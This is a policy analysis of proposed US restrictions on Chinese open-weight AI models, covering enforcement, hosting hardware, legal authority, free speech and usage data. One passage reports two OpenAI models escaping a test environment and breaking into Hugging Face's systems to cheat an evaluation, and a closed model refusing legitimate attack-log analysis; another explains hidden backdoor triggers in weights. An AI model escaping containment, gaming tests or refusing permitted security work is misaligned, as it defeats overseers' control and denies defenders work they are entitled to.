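That exceeds the saving, so the bank does better to drop Qwen, even though it sees only a one in five chance of a rule that year. At the same odds, a start-up that saves $200,000 and could switch for $500,000 has an expected loss of only $100,000, so it would keep the model. The bank drops the model once it puts the chance of a rule above about 13%, while the start-up keeps it until that chance exceeds 40%. Officials could therefore get banks to stop using the model with a few speeches and an advisory, while most start-ups continued to use it.

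Ball thought the government would want the largest cloud companies to remain willing to serve Chinese models, because if they withdrew, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers" and probably end up less secure. The liability order that the White House had considered would have put pressure on those same companies.

Companies also have less protection under a threatened ban than under a written order, because they can't apply for a waiver from a threat. An agency that can't comply with the DHS order against DeepSeek can apply for a waiver, and a supplier can challenge an order in court.

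Cursor offers some evidence that the pressure works. It told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", although no rule required it to. But it said only that it would explore the change, and it was speaking to politicians who were investigating it. Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch. SpaceX agreed to buy the company in June and completed the purchase in August, and Cursor has helped to train SpaceX's own Grok models, as Mint points out. SpaceX might have wanted Cursor to replace Kimi with Grok regardless of what Congress did.

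"Geopolitical risk" could include Chinese as well as US policy, since China had proposed licensing exports of its most advanced models a month before the committees published their report. Not every company reacted as Cursor did. Airbnb told Reuters in November that it still used a limited number of Chinese models through American providers. Cursor's case shows that a company under congressional scrutiny may reconsider using a lawful model, but not how many others would do so or how much of the decision came from fear of a rule.

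### What the critics of a ban would do instead

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues for testing advanced Chinese models, setting standards for them and restricting them in sensitive uses. It rejects both banning the models and ignoring their security risks. The proposal is close to what the House chairmen want for infrastructure, but relies more on testing to decide where restrictions belong.

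The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had worked out parts of such a policy in June. CNAS (2026) recommended that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release and set testing practices for cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers. It wanted assessors to concentrate on what a system can do, and not only on how far it trails American ones. An attacker could still use a model that is six months out of date to try to break into a bank.

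An early assessment is useful because companies adopt a model quickly after release. Officials can test published weights without the developer's cooperation, but 72 hours is a short time to study a model with trillions of parameters. A hurried assessment could find that a model readily obeys malicious instructions but miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

MacCarthy would require all advanced models to pass the same safety tests before entering the American market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Regulators could withdraw a model later if further testing revealed a flaw. He argues that treating Chinese models as too risky while excusing similar American ones would be "using safety concerns as a smokescreen for protectionism". He answers the objection that China might refuse to submit its models by pointing out that China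 already requires developers, including American ones, to get approval before offering a model to the public there. He also considers reviews of Chinese open models feasible because the US standards institute NIST has made a preliminary analysis of K3.

Under MacCarthy's proposal, a regulator could order cloud companies to stop selling access to a model that failed testing, and law-abiding businesses would probably stop using it, but people who had already downloaded it would still have it. The same would be true of an American open-weight model, which supports his case for equal treatment but also shows how important it is to test models before release.

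JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, who is also a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wants officials to regulate "conduct, not code". He wants them to prosecute people who obtain model outputs through fraudulent accounts or steal trade secrets, and to keep advanced chips from prohibited organisations. He notes that similar alarm in Washington over strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021 did not lead to an outright ban on either. The chairmen could answer that, under conduct rules, officials can punish a Chinese developer only after it has released the model, and that American prosecutors cannot reach the developer. Prosecution would also not fix a weakness in the weights that an American hospital is already using.

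Uren puts the most weight on building American competitors. He opposed an outright ban in July, and in November he called the committees' proposal for a national initiative "great". He says open-weight models from American companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab aren't as good as the Chinese ones. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby fiercely against any plan to let others train on their models' outputs. Better American models would address the worry about dependence, but only after some delay. They would not make misuse harder, because an attacker can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too.

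### Data flows, weights and dependence

The participants disagree partly because they are worried about different dangers. The data flows that prompted the first DeepSeek bans matter less in this dispute, because running the weights on American servers avoids them. Airbnb defends its use of Chinese models by saying that they run only through approved American providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected". Moolenaar replied that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

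The chairmen say some of those risks are in the weights. They write that a company that brings in a model also brings in its developers' influence, including the choices that determine how the model processes information and carries out tasks. The government's 2025 tests of DeepSeek support part of this. Besides the security weaknesses, the tests found that DeepSeek gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers as American models did on a set of politically sensitive questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This fault is much more serious in a tool that summarises the news than in one that sorts delivery complaints.

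The chairmen also fear faults that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Someone could in principle train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger were a sequence of four words from a list of 10,000, there would be 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 317 years to try them all. Real testers would search more cleverly, but failing to find a trigger still would not prove that none existed.

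Uren finds this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have security risks that are hard to detect, and companies should plan for them wherever the model comes from. DoorDash, for example, treats everything the model produces or proposes to do as untrusted. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that outsiders can look inside an open model but not a closed one. Uren's reply is convincing for a chatbot with little power to act, but weaker for a model that controls equipment. Even one undetected fault there could do great harm, and a buyer may reasonably consider who would have a motive to plant one.

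The chairmen's broadest concern is dependence on Chinese AI, which would worry them even if the models had no faults. They compare it to Huawei and ZTE network equipment and DJI drones, which American users bought because they were cheap and worked well, and which were in wide use by the time Washington acted. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China argue that state funds and subsidised computing let Chinese developers charge prices their American rivals struggle to match, and that licence terms are already changing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

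American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, but the gap depends on how a company uses the models, and the committees did not assess the cost of self-hosting a Chinese model. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect because a downloaded model needs no spare parts from its maker. A company that has Kimi K2.5 can keep running it whatever Moonshot decides.

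The company can't count on getting the next version. AI improves so fast that a model the company is free to keep may be uncompetitive within a year, and by then it may have built its products around that family of models. DoorDash offers mixed evidence of this dependence, since it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once but might need six months for those embedded in larger systems.

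### Whether a partial ban is worth having

The chairmen's least contested proposal is to exclude Chinese models from the government's own systems. Schnapper-Casteras accepts that the government may decline to buy particular AI products or may favour American ones. Federal demand would also give American developers a customer, which the chairmen say would encourage private buyers.

Infrastructure is a harder case, because private companies run much of it and the chairmen's proposal applies to "sensitive functions". Removing Qwen from a power company that used it to tidy up meeting notes would bring little benefit. But if Qwen recommended which lines to switch off in a storm, a hidden fault could leave a city without electricity. A rule that distinguished between these uses would remove most of the risk and place only a modest burden on companies, but someone would have to decide about the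 many uses in between, such as a program that ranks repairs by urgency.

Schnapper-Casteras also asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Cursor's Composer 2 is an example of the first. If "Chinese-developed" covers such models, a federal contractor's programmers might have to stop using an American product. Otherwise, a supplier could avoid the ban by training a Chinese model a little further and renaming it. The chairmen's answer is their proposed provenance standard, which would let buyers learn a model's origins but would not settle which models count as "Chinese-developed".

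A partial ban can also affect products it doesn't cover. A company that sells the same product to a federal agency and to supermarkets may find it cheaper to remove a Chinese model altogether than to maintain two versions. The chairmen would probably welcome that. Y Combinator's signatories would see it as the loss of choice they had warned about, and one Congress had never voted for.

### Attackers and defenders

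In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, but the requests contained real attack commands, so the model's safeguards treated them as hacking and refused them. The company then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own hardware, and none of its sensitive data left its servers. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events, and Hugging Face reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

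For opponents of a ban, this is the best example of what defenders would lose. An attacker who has already decided to break the law would ignore a ban on use, but a hospital's security team would obey it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether cutting off one supplier of a capability controls the capability or only determines who can use it easily. K3's weights were on servers around the world by August, so for determined attackers a ban would affect ease of use more than access.

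The chairmen cite a series of break-ins in late September and early October, when an attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model to get into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. They also cite an American developer, which reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits without help, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered that model too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had found in July that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. The chairmen conclude that American companies can no longer assume a safe lead in cybersecurity.

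These are good reasons to worry about what developers publish, but poor reasons to forbid American companies to use it, because no American rule on use would have stopped the attacker in South Korea. A ban could still help defenders by keeping easily hijacked models out of systems that attackers might target, and the government's tests of DeepSeek suggest that this benefit is real. The benefit applies to models that handle outside material such as email, but hardly to a security team that runs a model on an isolated machine to read its own logs.

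The chairmen's narrower proposal could therefore cause trouble for the agencies and power companies it is meant to protect, because they have security teams too. When Congress banned DeepSeek from the Pentagon, it allowed waivers for testing and mission-critical work. A similar exception for investigating attacks would answer most of this objection.

The chairmen would prefer defenders to have American models, and have said that defenders should not have to choose between restricted American models and capable Chinese ones. But when Anthropic shut off its models in June, the security organisations using Claude Mythos 5 also lost access, and even the first to get an exemption waited two weeks. A security team with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working during that time.

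## What a nationwide ban could enforce

The House chairmen's proposals would leave most American companies free to run a Chinese model on their own machines. Congress could go further and make it illegal to distribute, host or use Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 anywhere in the United States. Officials could enforce that law fairly well against companies that openly supply the model, but hardly at all against someone who keeps a copy on a private disk. Most people would have little use for a private copy, though, because K3 is too large to run on the computers they own.

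### Repositories, app stores and payments

Moonshot published K3's weights by 27 July 2026, as it had promised. The files take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). At 1 gigabit per second, they download in just under three and a half hours.

Hugging Face is an American company, so a US order could make it delete Moonshot's page, other users' mirrors and any derivative models its staff could identify. The company could also block new uploads whose hashes match those of K3's files. Officials would soon notice if it disobeyed, because its pages must be easy for the public to find to be useful. But the model's documentation page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, also links to ModelScope, a repository that Alibaba runs in China. An American could download the files from there, use a torrent, or copy them from someone who had downloaded them in July.

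MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would ban only models that fail a safety test, but he thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty of enforcing such a ban. Most people get open-weight models from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these companies. A ban would push the model into illicit channels, where ordinary businesses would not look for it. MacCarthy compares this to gun laws, which governments enforce even though criminals break them. The comparison is imperfect, since a gun has to be manufactured and copying a file costs almost nothing, but he is probably right about ordinary businesses. He concedes that a US ban would not reach hosts outside American jurisdiction, and proposes to close this gap through cooperation with other countries, especially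 China.

App stores are easier to police. An official could check compliance by searching the store. The law Congress passed against TikTok in 2024 lets the government fine a store up to $5,000 for each American user who gets the app through it, but doesn't penalise users. Apple and Google removed TikTok when the law took effect in January 2025, then restored it in February after the Justice Department assured them it would not enforce the law. The law covers apps on which people see what other users post, so Congress would probably have to amend it to cover a chatbot. People who had already installed Kimi's app would keep it, and anyone could still try the website. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says a VPN, which routes a user's traffic through another country, would get an individual or small company past a block on the website,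 but that missing apps and payment restrictions would be more effective.

The Treasury could forbid American banks and card companies to process payments to Moonshot. Banks already check recipients' names against sanctions lists, so they would catch most direct payments. A company that generates a billion tokens a month through Moonshot's API, at $15 per million, owes $15,000 a month, which is hard to hide. It could pay a reseller in another country, but the reseller's name would then appear in its accounts. Blocking payments would not stop people from using the free chat service.

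Downloading the weights doesn't require a payment either, but K3's licence gives the government some leverage over large hosts that R1's MIT licence did not. Willison reports that a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it sells access to models and its corporate group has had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. If the Treasury prohibited dealings with Moonshot, an American host of that size could not lawfully sign, and would have to stop hosting K3 or infringe the licence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling "the stack around it", so sanctions would mostly affect what the developers sell.

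### Why most users need a host

Moonshot stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in a format called MXFP4, which takes four bits for each:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The format also stores an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest of the 1.56 terabytes is probably parts of the model that Moonshot stores at higher precision.

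A large model has to be held in the memory of specialised AI chips to answer at a useful speed. A common type of server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total, which is too little for K3. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running it on 16 of these chips. One server is enough if it has eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. That is the minimum in the official instructions for vLLM, a program for running models, according to Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial services and has not published a minimum, according to Northflank (2026).

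R1 became much easier to run after Unsloth compressed it to a fifth of its size. K3 cannot be shrunk as much, because Moonshot trained it to work at about four bits per weight, whereas DeepSeek published R1 at eight. If someone compressed K3 as severely as Unsloth compressed R1, it would still take up about 550 gigabytes, and its answers would get worse.

A patient owner can avoid AI chips almost entirely. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes old two-processor servers with some help from a graphics chip. This is conceivable because K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or roughly 55 gigabytes. A server that reads 200 gigabytes a second from ordinary memory would need at least 0.28 seconds per token:

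55 gigabytes ÷ 200 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.28 seconds

K3 always reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning and the answer totaled 10,000 tokens, the user would wait about 46 minutes. Someone with one important question, harmful or not, might accept that wait, but no company could run a customer-service desk at that speed.

Most users therefore depend on a host, and a ban could forbid American companies to host K3. On the day Moonshot released the weights, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter. NVIDIA (2026) added it to its site on 20 August. Companies that sell access have to advertise it, so officials would find most of them with a search engine. Identifying a host that sold K3 under another name would be harder and would require a statistical test of the model's outputs.

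Customers who rent bare machines and load K3 themselves are harder to detect. Hyperstack loaded the model this way in a demonstration on 28 July, a day after its release. It used 32 older NVIDIA chips, which vLLM's instructions did not list as suitable, and had the model answering 11 minutes after starting the software. Renting all 32 costs $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. A cloud company would see only that a customer had rented four servers and copied a very large set of files onto them, just as it would if the customer were running a lawful model of the same size.

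The government could require cloud companies to ask customers which models they run and to record the answers. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs, but those rules never took effect. A customer could also keep using a banned model by lying. Inspecting customers' disks would be more reliable, but it could expose confidential data, and customers often encrypt that data so inspectors couldn't read it.

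People can run small models on their own computers, without a hosting provider. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the distilled models that DeepSeek released with R1, at 27.5 gibibytes, or about 30 gigabytes. The model stores each weight in 16 bits, but at four bits it would take up between 7 and 8 gigabytes and fit on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, would take up about 14 gigabytes at four bits, so a well-equipped laptop could run it.

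| Model | Size of the files | What can run it | Effect of a ban on American hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | One server with eight B300 chips, or two with eight 141-gigabyte chips each | Most individuals and small companies could download it but not run it at a useful speed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 gigabytes | One server with eight 141-gigabyte chips | Companies with their own server could continue; others would need the compressed version |
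| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 gigabytes, or about 14 at four bits | A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory | Almost none |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30 gigabytes, or about 7 at four bits | A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory | Almost none |

A hosting ban would thus make K3 and its equally large successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, hard to use. These are also among the models officials worry about most. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark drawn from Japanese financial certification exams, open-weight models with more parameters generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.82 across nine models.

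The advantage of size doesn't last, however. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, released in October, has about half as many parameters as three trillion-parameter models that it beat on the same benchmark. At four bits per weight, it would need roughly 250 gigabytes, which a single older server can hold. If developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models, a ban on hosting would delay the use of a given level of ability, and governments would often have to extend the ban to new models.

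American hosts also have foreign competitors. A business in Ohio could buy access to K3 from a company in Singapore and would probably get the same answers. The Ohio business's bank or network provider might notice, but the company in Singapore would not have broken Singaporean law.

### Companies and people with their own copies

A ban on use could require every American company to delete K3 and certify the deletion. Large companies would mostly comply, because they have lawyers, auditors and many employees who might report them. Lawsuits and takeovers would expose some of the companies that kept it. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* notes that the origin of a company's models is already becoming an issue in due diligence (the checks a buyer makes before a purchase) and in discovery (the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence).

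A company that wanted to keep using the model could run it in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators would have little chance of detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware. It could also move the work to a foreign subsidiary, but it might then face cloud providers' identity checks and the parts of American export law that apply abroad. Most companies would not find the risk worthwhile, since they can buy a lawful American model, though at a higher price.

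Individuals aren't audited, so a ban would be harder to enforce against them. The government could order a person to delete a copy only if it knew that the person had one. Hugging Face's download records might identify some account holders, but not people who used a torrent or got the files from a friend. Police would find most copies only by accident. This hardly matters for K3, because few people can run it at home. A ban on the small models, which run well on home computers, would be almost impossible to enforce against their users.

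### Emergency powers and their exemption

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, so a president who wanted a ban quickly would look to existing powers. The broadest are in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the Act lets the government block dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. That clearly covers payments to and contracts with Moonshot.

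The Act may not cover the weights. Congress amended it in 1988 and again in 1994 so that presidents could not use it to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption applies to any format, and its examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs. In 2020, President Trump used the Act against TikTok. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, partly because users' videos were informational materials and a ban on the app would indirectly regulate them.

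A developer could argue that weights are a long list of numbers derived from text, and that a file on a server is legally no different from one on a CD-ROM. The government would answer that weights are a digital machine part, which nobody reads to learn anything. The Treasury's sanctions regulations generally limit the exemption to material that is already "fully created and in existence". A downloaded file of weights meets that condition, but Moonshot's API does so less clearly because it generates each answer on request. The president's emergency powers may therefore be stronger against the hosted service than against the files, as were most of the earlier measures against DeepSeek.

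The Commerce Department has more specialised rules, which grew out of an executive order of May 2019. They let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk. "Transaction" here includes installing or using a product as well as buying it. The draft rules on domestic supply chains that officials circulated in 2025 probably rely on these powers.

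In June 2024 the department used them to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software. The company had to stop selling it to new American customers in July and stop updating it at the end of September. The department told existing users that they would face no legal penalty if they kept it. This was a sensible way to ban an antivirus program because it becomes useless without updates, so customers soon had reason to replace it. K3 receives no updates and would work as well after such an order as before. To have the same effect, the department would have to prohibit the use of K3 as well as its supply, and find the people using it.

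The 2019 order also relies on the emergency powers Act, so the exemption for informational materials limits these rules. The department would have a stronger legal basis for prohibiting a service that connects to a Chinese company than for prohibiting possession of a file.

Export law is a poor substitute, because it restricts what leaves the United States and K3 came from abroad. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not stop downloads, because downloading a published model sends the company nothing. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule went further by applying American export law to closed model weights trained anywhere in the world, if the developer had used facilities built around American AI chips, according to the National Law Review. In May 2026, the government's audit office concluded that the announcement suspending the rule was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have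 submitted to Congress. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares the exception for published weights to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". Closing the exception would let the department control exports of American open-weight models, but an American company could still use K3 at home.

### Senator Hawley's import ban

A statute could avoid several of these problems, because Congress can override the exemption it wrote in 1988. Senator Josh Hawley proposed one on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also prohibit exporting American AI technology to China and restrict joint research and investment.

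The bill, which Congress has not passed, would punish importing with the penalties in export law. A person who wilfully broke the ban could face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty would be about $300,000, rising with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. These penalties are severe for someone who downloads a free model onto a laptop.

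The import ban would also cover less than its penalties suggest, because the bill would not make it a crime to keep files downloaded before the ban took effect. If an American downloaded R1 from Hugging Face's servers in Virginia after that, a prosecutor would have to argue that copying a file from one American computer to another counts as an import.

In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power over imported "articles" did not extend to digital data that arrives over the internet. The ruling complicates MacCarthy's suggestion that American companies take complaints about stolen technology to the commission. Hawley's bill covers "technology or intellectual property", which fits a file better than "articles" does, but mentioning downloads explicitly would be safer.

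### Code as speech

Even a well-drafted statute must satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts first applied the amendment to published software in the 1990s, during a dispute over encryption. At the time, the government classed encryption programs as munitions, so anyone putting one on the internet needed an export licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program named Snuffle and a paper about it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that he needed official permission before he could speak. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, as Lawfare recounts. Before the court could rule, the State Department settled and let him post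 the material. The opinion has no legal force, though supporters of open-weight models often cite *Bernstein* as if it settled the law. Other courts have borrowed its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That ruling still stands, but the court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules on encryption were lawful. It also said that the government could consider what a program does when it runs.

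The Second Circuit decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) on that distinction. Eric Corley published a hacker magazine whose website had posted DeCSS, a short program that decrypts DVDs. Film studios sued under a copyright law against such tools, and a judge ordered him to stop posting the program or knowingly linking to it. The Second Circuit agreed that the code was speech but upheld the order because it targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any idea the code expressed.

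By then many other websites had copies of DeCSS. The trial judge admitted he was troubled by the argument that an order would come too late, but he issued the order anyway. People kept sharing the program and printed it on T-shirts. *Corley* is the best precedent for a ban on posting K3 because it shows that a court may uphold an order against distributing a file even when the order cannot make the file unavailable.

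The precedent gives less support for banning K3. Under the court's test, a restriction must not burden substantially more speech than the government's purpose requires. DeCSS only decrypted DVDs, and Congress had prohibited tools for doing that. People use K3 to write software, summarise documents and study for exams, so if the government banned the whole model because it can also help with hacking, it would have to explain why a narrower rule against hacking was not enough.

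Weights also differ from source code, which programmers write and read, because nobody can learn what an author thought by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* likewise calls the free-speech objections to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, "quite weak". One of those objections was that the bill would make it harder for companies to distribute weights.

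Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that language models differ from other software because they model expression itself, and so have a claim to protection as "pure speech". A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that its rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The article acknowledges that the claim is contestable. The argument also seems too broad, because it would apply to a printing press, which is built entirely for expression but which nobody would call speech.

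Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies partly on Americans' right to receive ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. This argument suits K3 better than one about weights because it doesn't depend on the rights of Moonshot, which, as a foreign company operating in China, has none under the First Amendment. An American who uses K3 to read about Chinese history could object to losing its answers. The government could reply that many other models remain available, but the Court did not uphold the postal law on the ground that Americans could read other pamphlets.

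In its most recent decision on a Chinese-owned service, in January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok, chiefly because the app collected large amounts of data on Americans that China might obtain. Officials could defend a ban on Kimi's app in the same way, but they would have to rely on dangers in the weights themselves to defend a ban on using a copy of K3 on an American server.

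### Building a rule that could survive

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sound advice for a legislature, since it can't know how the courts will rule and would lose the whole scheme if it left the protections out and the courts decided that weights are speech. Courts have long required safeguards when officials license speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and required prompt review by a judge.

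A statute should avoid the secrecy of the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which the department never published. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, objected that the public could see neither the specific threat nor the legal authority, and called the controls "a prior restraint or a licensing system". A statute could require the government to name the model, publish as much of its evidence as security allowed, and defend the decision in court within weeks. That delay would be tolerable for an American model whose weights were still private, because its developer could wait. For K3, a few more weeks would change little, because thousands of people could have made copies before the procedure began.

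Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce these risks at chokepoints such as the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models, but face legal and practical obstacles when officials apply them to the weights. In a passage reproduced in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, he says he expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the United States does.

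K3's hardware needs support Khawam's argument. Far fewer companies can rent out dozens of advanced chips than people have a spare disk, and a company that retrains a model for customers has an address and a bank account. A rule on these services also raises fewer free-speech problems than a rule on publishing or reading. But the same chips run lawful and unlawful models, so the supplier has to know what its customer is doing. Regulating Khawam's chokepoints also does little about a model that runs on a laptop, and someone who can retrain such a model at home doesn't need a customisation service.

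*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. A US ban could affect other countries' sovereignty because American companies run much of the world's cloud computing. If Congress forbade these companies to host K3 anywhere, a hospital in Lyon that rented the model from one of them would lose access, even though French law allowed its use. If Congress forbade hosting only for customers in the United States, the hospital could keep using K3, but an American company could try to get it through a French affiliate, so the cloud provider would have to find out who was really using the model.

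## What happened to use while the bans spread, 2025 to 2026

Congress has not passed a nationwide American ban, so nobody can measure the effect of one. Narrower bans on officials' use began in early 2025, and use of Chinese models has grown very quickly since then. Most of the evidence comes from two American companies, the gateway OpenRouter and the repository Hugging Face. Each counts only what goes through its own systems, and the published totals don't separate people who work under a ban from everyone else.

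### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter's gateway for *State of AI* (2026). Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% over a few months of 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Their average share was 13%.

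The share then rose much further. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, put it at close to 60% of all OpenRouter tokens in the summer of 2026, nearly three times the January share. That implies a January share of around 20%. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, give roughly 61%, but their figure covers only traffic to the most-used models.

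Uren (2026), in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, reports a similar number for American customers, who sent 60% of their token requests to open-weight models in August. Most but not all of these models were Chinese, so the Chinese share of American requests was between 30% and 60%. The eWeek headline *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* puts it at the top of that range. The two reports may cover different weeks, or eWeek's figure may include Chinese models whose weights are not public.

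Two further measures compare open-weight models only with each other. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese developers had 72.7% of the traffic to the ten busiest open models on OpenRouter in January 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers and found that, among those that used a single family of models, Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, and Alibaba's Qwen alone made up nearly half.

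| Source | Total being divided | Whose share | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogin and Frankel, summer 2026 | All tokens on OpenRouter | Chinese models | Close to 60% |
| Graylin and Rosenwasser, July 2026 | Tokens of OpenRouter's top models | Chinese open-weight models | About 61% |
| Uren, August 2026 | US token requests on OpenRouter | Open-weight models from any country | 60% |
| Lambert and Brand, January 2026 | Tokens of OpenRouter's ten busiest open models | Chinese models | 72.7% |
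| *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, August 2026 | Open-weight choices in papers using one model family | Chinese models | 60.5% |

None of these figures is a share of all AI use. For example, a bank that buys directly from OpenAI sends nothing through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and companies that want to switch easily between models. They are probably more sensitive to price than most, and cheap Chinese models suit them.

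Token share also differs from spending share. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026), so its tokens cost about seven times as much on average as other companies' tokens.

Tokens also don't measure the amount of work done, because some models write much more than others to finish the same task. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with 63 million for the median model. If K3 and a median model each did half of a company's work, K3 would account for 67% of the output tokens.

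Use looks more modest in surveys and spending records. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that among AI-buying customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, 6.1% paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms run American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated business purchases. Quartz reports a survey by the polling firm SSRS in which 36% of Americans used ChatGPT every week and 26% used Google's Gemini. The growth in the use of Chinese models was therefore mostly among developers, and many people who benefit from it never choose a model themselves.

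Taboga finds that in the 18 months after R1's release, use of Chinese and open-weight models rose sharply while use of closed models also kept growing. The growing share of Chinese models therefore does not mean that people stopped using American ones. Cheaper models probably led companies to automate tasks that had previously cost too much.

### Downloads and derivatives

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2025, people had downloaded the Chinese models 97 million times and the American ones 177 million times. A year later, the totals were 1.15 billion for the Chinese models and 723 million for the American ones. The Chinese models overtook the American ones in the summer of 2025, while US states and agencies were still adding bans on DeepSeek.

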